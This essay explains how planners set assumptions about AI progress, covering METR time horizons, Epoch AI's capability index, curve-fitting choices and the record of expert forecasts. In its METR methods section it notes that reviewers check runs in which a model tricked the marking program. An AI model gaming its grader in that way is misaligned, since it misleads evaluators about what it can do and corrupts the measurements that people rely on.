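# Setting planning assumptions about AI progress without a long historical record

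## What has to be assumed, and how short the record is

Planning assumptions about AI progress are the rates of improvement that governments, companies and research bodies write into budgets, hiring plans and safety rules before anyone knows how fast AI will improve. A pension fund can base its assumed return on shares on more than a century of prices, but anyone assuming a rate for AI has measurements that start in 2019, most of them on models released since 2023. Specialists disagree about whether the pace has already changed.

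A planning assumption is a value or range that an organisation adopts now to make decisions, with a stated time horizon and a rule for revising it. Suppose a public agency has to set a three-year budget for AI evaluation, the testing of what AI systems can do. Tests become too easy as systems improve, so the agency must decide now how difficult its tests should be in three years and estimate what they will cost to write. It might assume that the length of task the best systems can finish will double every five months, and commit to reviewing that figure every six months, or sooner if a new system solves nearly everything in the test set.

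A forecast states what someone believes will happen, usually with a probability, and can be judged against later events. The agency could hold a forecast centred on six months and still plan on five, because a test set that turns out too easy leaves it unable to measure anything, while one that turns out too hard costs some money but can be used later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, makes the general point that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may still choose differently because their values, options and tolerance for risk differ. A scenario is a possible course of events that planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is, as defence planners do with wars. A target is what somebody is trying to bring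 about. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions one such target, OpenAI's aim of building an AI researcher by March 2028. An agency that copied that date into its budget would be treating another organisation's goal as a planning assumption.

A planner can assume a rate of growth over time or a return, meaning the gain per unit of input, such as money or research effort. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates both on a capability scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The paper's average estimate is that ten times the computing power in training adds about 0.39 units, and that better methods would add about 0.3 units a year if computing power stayed constant, though that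 second figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. A planner who expects spending to keep rising as before can use the 0.55 figure, but one who expects it to level off needs the other two, which are much less certain.

### Exponential growth and doubling times

Most growth assumptions about AI are exponential, meaning the quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every d months, it reaches x₀ · 2^(t/d) after t months. Over 24 months, a seven-month doubling time gives 24/7, or about 3.4, doublings and multiplies the starting value by about 11. A four-month doubling time gives six doublings and multiplies it by 64.

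| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 512 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 28 times | 147 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 35 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |

Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The distance from one hour to two is the same as from ten hours to twenty, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. The slope of that line, its average rise per month on the logarithmic scale, is called the drift. A shorter doubling time means a larger drift.

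These multiples affect how much the agency would spend on testing. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, pays programmers at least $50 an hour to attempt its test tasks, to measure how long each task takes a person. Suppose the agency's hardest tasks today take 16 hours, and it wants them to keep pace with the best systems. After 24 months, they would have to take about 170 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, if the length doubled every seven months, or 1,024 hours, about half a year, if it doubled every four. At $50 an hour, having four people attempt each of thirty such tasks would cost about $1 million in the first case and $6 million in the second. The second case also assumes that the agency can find people willing to leave their jobs for six months to attempt a task.

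The assumed pace also changes forecast dates, since a tenfold rise takes 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a fast 2027 would leave, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the number most often extrapolated in this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. It measures a task's difficulty in human hours, not how long the AI runs. An AI agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

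METR starts with a collection of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that marks the result. Tasks in the first collection ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Version 1.1, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how each task is assigned a human time. METR times skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks rely on such estimates.

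The AI model then gets the same instructions, a set of software tools and six independent runs at every task. (For the original study Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight.) Reviewers check suspicious runs for cases where the model tricked the marking program. What remains is a list of successes and failures on tasks of known length, to which METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

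log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). With t in minutes, a hypothetical model with α = 4.8 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 256 minutes. Its 80% horizon is only about 52 minutes, so planners have to specify the success rate when they state an assumption.

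The curve also hides how much success varies among tasks of similar length. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date and only then plots the horizons against release dates, so the straight line on the chart is a finding, not a result of the formula. Nguyen and Fithian accept that finding, but they re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found the human-time scale uneven. Between two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

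### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, pools many existing benchmarks (standard tests with a score) and needs no human times. Its method comes from Ho and colleagues, who assume that one number describes each model's capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score is then

score = σ(a · (C − D))

where σ is an S-curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. In the paper these were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Models that never sat the same test become comparable through other models that sat both.

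The scale has no natural zero, so WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, is assigned a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that test, the formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. This gap is small even though the two models differ greatly on hard problems, so an index needs difficult benchmarks to tell recent models apart. Epoch AI publishes the ECI on a rescaled version of the same scale.

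Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the single number is a simplification. Several Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts and worse on one that uses images. The index also lacks a unit that a planner can picture. Ho and colleagues supply one by fitting a line between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons. The line fits fairly well (R² of 0.85), and on it 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles in a little over four months. Assuming a steady number of index points per year therefore means assuming exponential growth in task length.

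### Which series exist, and how far back they go

METR's time-horizon series begins with GPT-2 in 2019. Its first version covered 33 models, 17 of which were state of the art when they came out. For version 1.1, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 models, 11 of them state of the art and none from before 2023. The three earliest points on the newer chart come from the old task set. METR has added models since, but it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no published time horizon.

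The ECI covers many more models, but its trend line uses only those that set a record on release, and the earliest of the notable models whose scores Ho and colleagues list is GPT-4, from March 2023. Anthropic's own version, the AECI, also includes models it has not released, but it follows a single developer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates on the company's own research tasks, but only from March to October 2026. On tasks of two to four hours, for instance, the rate rose from 23% to 46%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam prefers such data because they come from real work. Seven months of data is still very little for estimating a growth rate.

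The newest values in each of these series matter most to a planner, and in the two public series they are also the least certain. METR's curve can show where a model's ability ends only if the model fails some long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of those. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR could place its horizon only between five and 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at a four-month pace. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that one task more or less might have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to eight or 20. In May 2026 METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The newest ECI values are uncertain because few models have yet scored well on the newest benchmarks, so the fit cannot distinguish very hard benchmarks from extremely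 hard ones.

The estimated doubling time of AI time horizons is more reliable than the estimated horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic timing error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. If all the horizons are wrong by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. An error that grows with task length would change it, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out, because METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks.

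### Why the record is shorter than its years

Seven years of data is a short record, and individual benchmarks don't last nearly that long. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 reached 86.4% three years later. Since 2024 the best models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there is hardly any room left to improve. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate in this way within two years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on the replacement test can't be compared with the old ones, so they can't be joined into a long trend line. METR's human-time scale and Epoch AI's index are two ways around that problem.

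METR's own task suite has now gone through the same cycle. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Version 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. With those changes, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR introduced another set in November 2026, with far longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's account of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that capabilities are getting harder to measure. A planner who compares this year's doubling time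 with last year's may be comparing results from two different sets of tasks.

The 11 or 17 leading models are also not independent pieces of evidence. Each developer builds its next model on the data, code and methods of the last, and good ideas soon reach competitors. Every model that set a record in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A single change of technique improved all of them, so as evidence of how often such changes happen, they are closer to one observation than to a dozen. The models are also tested on the same tasks, so an error in measuring how long one ten-hour task takes shifts the estimates for all the recent models in the same direction.

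### Four anchors

With so short a record, planning assumptions depend heavily on their anchor, the starting point before any adjustment. Evaluation groups such as METR and Epoch AI, and the forecasters who build on their charts, mostly extend the rate of the last few years. Policy analysts often use expert forecasts, drawn from the surveys of researchers and the forecasting platforms that Sarma and colleagues review for government readers. Economists tend to prefer long-run averages from older and wider series, and they can point to American manufacturing, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The fourth anchor is a judgement that the pattern of progress has changed and older data are now misleading. Some forecasters adopted it in November 2026, after METR's investigators found, according to The Indian Express, that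 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

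## The case for extending the measured trend

Extending a measured trend means assuming that a series will keep growing at its past rate. This requires no theory of why AI improves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's original paper, attributes the rise in time horizons mainly to better reasoning, better use of tools and greater reliability. Bigger budgets, more chips and new training methods underlie those improvements. Each of these causes is hard to predict, but their combined effect has been fairly steady, and the trend already includes it. A forecaster who instead builds an estimate from separate assumptions about chips, data and research has to get all of them right, as well as how they interact.

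A steady trend isn't guaranteed to continue, especially when the record covers only seven years. The best evidence that trends tend to continue comes from outside AI, where researchers can compare thousands of extrapolations with what happened next.

### Evidence from 53 other technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) took yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to plastics and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they made forecasts from past dates by assuming that the average yearly change over the previous five years would continue. They then compared these forecasts, 6,391 in all, with the actual costs for up to 20 years afterwards.

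Their model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift, and n is that year's random shock. Someone who fits an ordinary trend line expects the series to return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the shocks add up. A planner who uses this model extends the trend from the latest value, even if that value lies well above or below a line through the older ones.

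The model also predicts how large the errors will be. Suppose the yearly shocks have variance K², and a forecaster estimates the drift from m past years and looks h years ahead. The shocks still to come add K² · h to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, by an amount with variance K²/m. The forecast repeats that mistake in each of the h years, which adds K² · h²/m. Together:

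error variance = K² · (h + h²/m)

Two years ahead, the part in brackets is 2.8 with five years of data and 2.2 with twenty. Ten years ahead, it is 30 and 15. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these numbers, so with five years of data instead of twenty it is about 13% larger at two years and 41% larger at ten. For the agency with a three-year testing budget, it is 18% larger. A short record is therefore a minor problem for that agency but a serious one for anyone planning power stations.

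Another drawback of short records is that the forecaster has to estimate K from the same few years. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the expected squared error, measured relative to the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This doubles the expected squared error for five years of data but adds only 12% for twenty. The central forecast gets no worse, but the range around it has to be wider. The correction works only with more than three past changes, and METR's record since 2024 has about two yearly ones. Using quarterly changes would help to estimate the noise but would not make the drift more certain, because the average change over a period depends only on the first and last values.

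In the tests, errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, whereas the formula treats each year's shock as independent. Using more years of past data gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond compared in detail. The errors include the effect of changes in some technologies' pace of improvement. More than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast.

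Information about causes seems to have improved forecasts less than one might expect. A rival method, Wright's law, relates a technology's cost to how many units manufacturers have made so far. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the errors from Wright's law were similar in size to those from the simple trend and nearly always had the same sign.

These results carry over to AI only in part. The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include nuclear power, whose costs rose, and a planner in the 1970s could not have known to leave it out. AI has also improved faster than anything in their data, where the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, halved in cost about every ten months. Faster technologies were less predictable, with yearly noise of roughly three quarters of the drift. If that ratio held for a time horizon doubling every seven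 months, a two-year forecast from five years of data would typically be wrong by a factor of nearly five in either direction. Nobody knows whether the ratio holds for progress this fast, or for task lengths as well as costs.

### Choosing the window

Anyone extending METR's trend has to choose a starting point for it. When METR introduced version 1.1 of its task suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for three estimation windows, each calculated on both the old suite and the new one.

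| Data used | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth in two years at the version 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 300 times |

The first row is the same for both sets partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

For the agency's 16-hour tasks, the longest window implies a length of about 210 hours in two years, or five weeks of full-time work. The middle window implies four and a half months, and the shortest implies well over two years, too long for the agency to time people on the tasks before it needs the results. All three figures come from extending the measured trend, and the method provides no way to tell which is right.

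The choice of which years to use mattered much less when METR began measuring the trend. In March 2025 its researchers found that the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. By January 2026 the rate since 2023 was 50% higher than the rate since 2019.

The estimates from the three windows differ by more than METR's margin of error. For the window since 2023, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which implies growth of 23 to 113 times over two years. The other two windows imply growth of 13 and 300 times, both outside that range. The interval reflects how the estimate might vary with a different set of tasks, assuming that 2023 was the right year to start.

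In Farmer and Lafond's data, using more history meant smaller errors, which favours the longest available window. That would be expected if each technology kept roughly the same average rate of improvement, but people dispute whether AI will. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, suggests using a window as long as the forecast, such as one year of data to look one year ahead or five years of data to look five years ahead. He adds that gradually giving older data less weight would be better than cutting them off. For the agency's three-year budget, his rule implies something near the 131-day figure. He offers no test of this rule of thumb, but it has a sensible basis, because a recent burst of progress is more likely to last another year than another five.

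### How much the newest estimates can bear

Every window a planner might pick ends with the newest models, which are the hardest to measure. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its success curves. The method had penalized steep curves, which made success appear to fall too gently as tasks got longer and so inflated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered horizons by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier language models (METR, 2026). The January doubling times predate the correction. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, so correcting for it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by about five days.

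A larger problem is that the test has no task longer than 30 hours. After the correction, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, but that result depended heavily on the shape of the curve. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Better results on easy tasks lowered the estimate because, without odd failures there to fit, the curve could fall more steeply.

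Excluding the tasks METR has made public had an even larger effect, cutting the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few public machine-learning problems on which the model did extremely well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the gap is mostly noise.

For a planner, the uncertainty in METR's estimates matters less than the choice of which period to fit the trend to. METR's intervals often extend to half or twice the central estimate, but with a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of two equals a little over four months of progress. Two-year projections based on the longest and shortest periods differ by a factor of 23.

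Some critics think the vertical axis of METR's chart is too arbitrary to support any prediction. In their 2025 essay *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argue that the time people need for a task depends on countless things unrelated to how hard it is for AI. For example, counting the words in a passage takes longer if the passage is longer. METR's chart put GPT-4 at four minutes, but Marcus and Davis say one could assemble one reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks on which it scored 50% at half a minute, and another on which it scored 50% at 20 minutes.

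This objection is strong against treating "four minutes" as a fact about GPT-4 in general. It is weaker against the doubling time, which doesn't depend on the level of the horizons. But a new set of tasks may shift some models' horizons more than others, which could change the doubling time. After revising its tasks, METR concluded that the new ones probably reflected a slightly different underlying trend. A planner who extends the trend is therefore using the rate for one particular mix of tasks.

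The trend has since held in at least one test with longer tasks. For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues evaluated publicly released models on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America reports that, with much longer tasks included, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, although models remained weaker on work that requires judgement. If the earlier trend had come only from the choice of short tasks, it should have stopped when longer ones were added, at least for work that a program can check.

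### Exponential growth or something faster

People who agree on the window can still disagree about the shape of the curve. On a superexponential curve, the doubling time keeps shrinking. In the extreme case, a hyperbolic curve, the quantity becomes infinite on a definite date. Growth can also level off.

The version 1.1 data are compatible with most of these. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curve shapes to the data. The table gives the average date at which three of them reach 50% success on two very long tasks. The fourth levels off and almost never reaches 50% on either task.

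| Shape of the trend | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law (here faster than exponential) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic on the logarithmic scale (faster still) | November 2027 | December 2029 |

All four curves fit the past data about equally well. The exponential and quadratic projections differ by ten months for the nearer milestone and by two and a half years for the further one.

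A METR researcher replied that data from earlier models would help to distinguish the curves, and guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit best from 2019 onwards. With the older data added, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but none fitted a visible bend in the data well. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, then tried two straight lines joined at a bend, which the fit placed in early 2024. A statistical comparison gave the two-line version 64% of the weight against a single line, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

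Hyperbolic curves have less support. One such fit that circulated online seemed better than the exponential until a reader found a mistake in it. When both curves were fitted with the same procedure, the exponential had a total error of 0.107 and the hyperbola 0.141. The four-curve comparison also estimated the date at which a hyperbola would become infinite, but the data hardly moved the estimate from its starting value.

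Because the fits match the data about equally well, the argument depends on why progress might accelerate. Hilton thinks it is unreasonable to give superexponential fits to METR's current data more than about 5% of the weight. He expects AI to eventually speed up AI research enough to bend the trend upward, and he accepts that progress could be faster in the near future than in the recent past. But he objects to treating the recent steepening as the start of a curve that will keep getting steeper.

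Hilton has a simpler explanation for the steepening. The newest models in the data he examined had all gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Developers had used little computing power for this at first, so they could increase the amount very quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their total computing power, the amount it uses can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) relies on the same reasoning to predict a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Another technique could produce another burst of progress, but the shape of this one doesn't show how often bursts occur. Hilton thinks the five-year trend is a better guide to their frequency because it may already include earlier bursts.

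He also gives a reason to expect exponential growth in particular. If a task is twice as long, a model in training gets feedback half as often, so it should need about twice as much computing power to learn. Time horizons should then grow exponentially for as long as developers can keep increasing computing power exponentially.

Hilton meant the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. One of its forecasters replied that they largely agreed about the data. The group had mostly finished the scenario before METR published its graph, and its original forecast gave equal weight to exponential and superexponential growth. The case for superexponential growth was conceptual. Going from one-hour projects to ten-hour projects requires new skills, such as planning ahead and recovering from mistakes. An AI that could already complete a million-year project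 would hardly need new skills for a ten-million-year one, yet the two steps are the same size on a logarithmic scale.

Hilton doubts that any such all-purpose skill exists, because the larger project also has to combine ten very complicated parts. The forecaster was not persuaded and attributed the remaining difference to intuition.

A related argument holds that an AI better than humans at everything could finish a task of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. To get from a few hours to infinity by some definite date, growth must at some stage be faster than exponential. Hilton answers that no complex system is perfectly reliable. An AI that succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks would complete ten in a row about 90% of the time and 69 in a row about half the time, so its 50% horizon on such a chain would be about 69 million years, which is finite. Exponential growth therefore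 remains mathematically possible, but a planner would hardly care about the difference between a horizon that long and an infinite one.

METR's position is somewhere between the two. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) calls the argument from infinite horizons a good one and expects superexponential growth eventually. It also points out that the AI Futures forecast is highly sensitive to the rate of acceleration, and that there is little data on this rate.

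For plans of two or three years, the shape of the curve matters less than the period used to measure the trend. An ordinary exponential at the rate since 2024 would extend a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 to a full calendar month, about 730 hours, by the summer of 2027, earlier than the quadratic curve in the table does. A planner worried about acceleration can cover much of it by using a wide range of constant rates, as Hilton also recommends. Over ten years this no longer works, and choosing a curve means choosing between different theories of AI progress.

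### How earlier extrapolations turned out

Few predictions about AI have reached their due date, and Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses. METR's first trend, however, is now old enough for a rough check. Its headline doubling time was seven months, but METR also noted in the original report that the pace since 2024 might be one doubling every three to five months, based on only six models. The table extends both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 with a horizon of 56 minutes, and uses four months for the faster rate. METR's later estimates use the original task set.

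| Model | At a seven-month pace | At a four-month pace | METR's estimate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 95 minutes | about 145 minutes | 138 minutes (68–281) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 135 minutes | about 265 minutes | 289 minutes (110–1,268) |

The faster rate came very close both times, and the headline rate was too low. But METR's intervals for both models also include the slower prediction, so these two models alone could not show which rate was right. In January 2026, METR said the growth it measured over 2025 was consistent with historical trends.

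More evidence against the longer window soon appeared. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), written by a METR employee, discusses forecasts for 2026 made when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month, the paper's software forecasts seemed much too conservative to their author. Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and the old trend implied a horizon of about six and a half hours for it. METR estimated 12 hours, nearly double that, although the estimate on private tasks, 7 hours 11 minutes, was close to the old trend.

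By contrast, Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overestimate how long a task AI can manage in real research, and that the overestimate has been growing. He bases this on company data about everyday work, so his objection is mainly to what the chart measures. He also grants that the forecasters he criticises have often been "stunningly accurate".

Extrapolating from loose milestones can mislead, as happened in mathematics. Hilton quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who had noticed that the time a good mathematician would need for the problems AI could solve was growing tenfold each year. It went from five seconds for school arithmetic to a minute for harder benchmark problems, then ten minutes for an olympiad qualifier and about 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The next step would be 15 hours. Brown concluded that AI would probably not solve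 anything like a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with a $1 million reward, before 2028, but he says it did so much sooner.

Hilton, who had also expected progress in mathematics to take longer, now wonders whether time horizons there have grown superexponentially after all. If a careful study confirmed this, he says, it would count against his argument and change how soon he expects AI to surpass people in other fields. He doesn't think the evidence is good enough yet. Epoch AI's index for mathematics has not accelerated over the same period, and the solutions that companies announce may come from problems that happened to suit AI. A commenter also disputed Brown's starting points. According to the commenter, at a constant success rate of about 83%, AI could solve one-minute problems in September 2024, ten-minute problems that December and Olympiad problems in July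 2025. By those dates, AI went from one-minute to 100-minute problems in ten months, so the trend Brown had extended was far too slow.

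## The case for relying on expert forecasts

People who work on AI know things that a trend line, which contains only the past values of one series, does not show. They know which data centres are under construction, which training methods have begun to bring smaller gains, and sometimes how an unreleased model performs. Hilton's point about the limits on scaling up reinforcement learning is an example, since nobody could infer it from METR's chart. Experts can also answer questions that no series covers, and they can give reasons, which a planner can check.

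Pooling their judgements should remove some of their mistakes. Suppose n people forecast the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average then has variance

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters' errors are unrelated, averaging 100 forecasts cuts the typical error to a tenth of one person's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 71%, and adding more forecasters would hardly help because they share the remaining error. A large panel is therefore much more accurate than a single expert only if its members know different things.

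### How researchers collect the forecasts

Researchers who study AI forecasts usually separate domain experts, who know the subject, from superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

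The Forecasting Research Institute brought both groups together in 2022 for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months, 169 participants worked on 172 questions. According to Rose Hadshar, who analysed some of the results with the institute, the tournament rewarded both accurate predictions and arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate. For a quantity such as the cost of training a model, participants gave a central estimate and four others, ranging from one with a 5% chance of being too high to one with a 5% chance of being too low. The institute took the median across participants. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

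The institute's current project, LEAP, surveys the same panel every month to track how its forecasts change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from industry, whom the institute compares with superforecasters and members of the public. The headline result is usually the median expert's answer, which leaves out much of the disagreement between experts that accounts for about half the variation in the forecasts.

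AI Impacts, a research group, polls a much larger and less selective sample every few years. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, who had all published at leading AI conferences. They answered once, without discussion and with no reward for being right. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's dates and probabilities, then averaged the curves.

Anyone can make a forecast on the website Metaculus and revise it at any time. Accurate forecasters earn points, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with deadlines between six months and more than six years away. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that 69 of them, about three fifths, had clear answers by June 2023.

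### How accurate the forecasts have been

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 XPT questions that now have answers. Nearly all the forecasters underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher than forecast on tests of mathematics, academic knowledge and the understanding of long texts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which domain experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across these four results, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups erred in the same direction, so pooling their forecasts could not remove the error. All four results came from the same kind of model, so the forecasting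 errors are not independent.

The participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively. The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, so the XPT gives no general reason to prefer either.

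The median forecast was more accurate than an individual forecaster's by about one standard deviation, but it showed no advantage over an algorithm that simply extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithm's success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The result suggests that experts won't routinely beat a trend line, though it is weaker evidence about fast-moving AI benchmarks.

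Forecasters did better on AI in 2025. The AI Digest had asked 421 people to predict where several measures would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
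| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath are the best evidence here for expert judgement. Both tests were so new that there was hardly a trend to extend, yet the median forecasts were almost exact. The forecasters had some help, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record to 24% around the time of the survey. They were also an unusual group. Most had no more than a few years' experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so a year of rapid progress favoured them.

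Knowledge of causes seems to have misled people forecasting scores on Cybench. Based on explanations from a few dozen of them, Epoch AI thinks that some ignored the existing trend because they considered the test hard. Others reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high scores because skill at breaking into computers would attract scrutiny. This was plausible, but the score still rose to 82%.

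LEAP's experts have also underestimated AI progress. In November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

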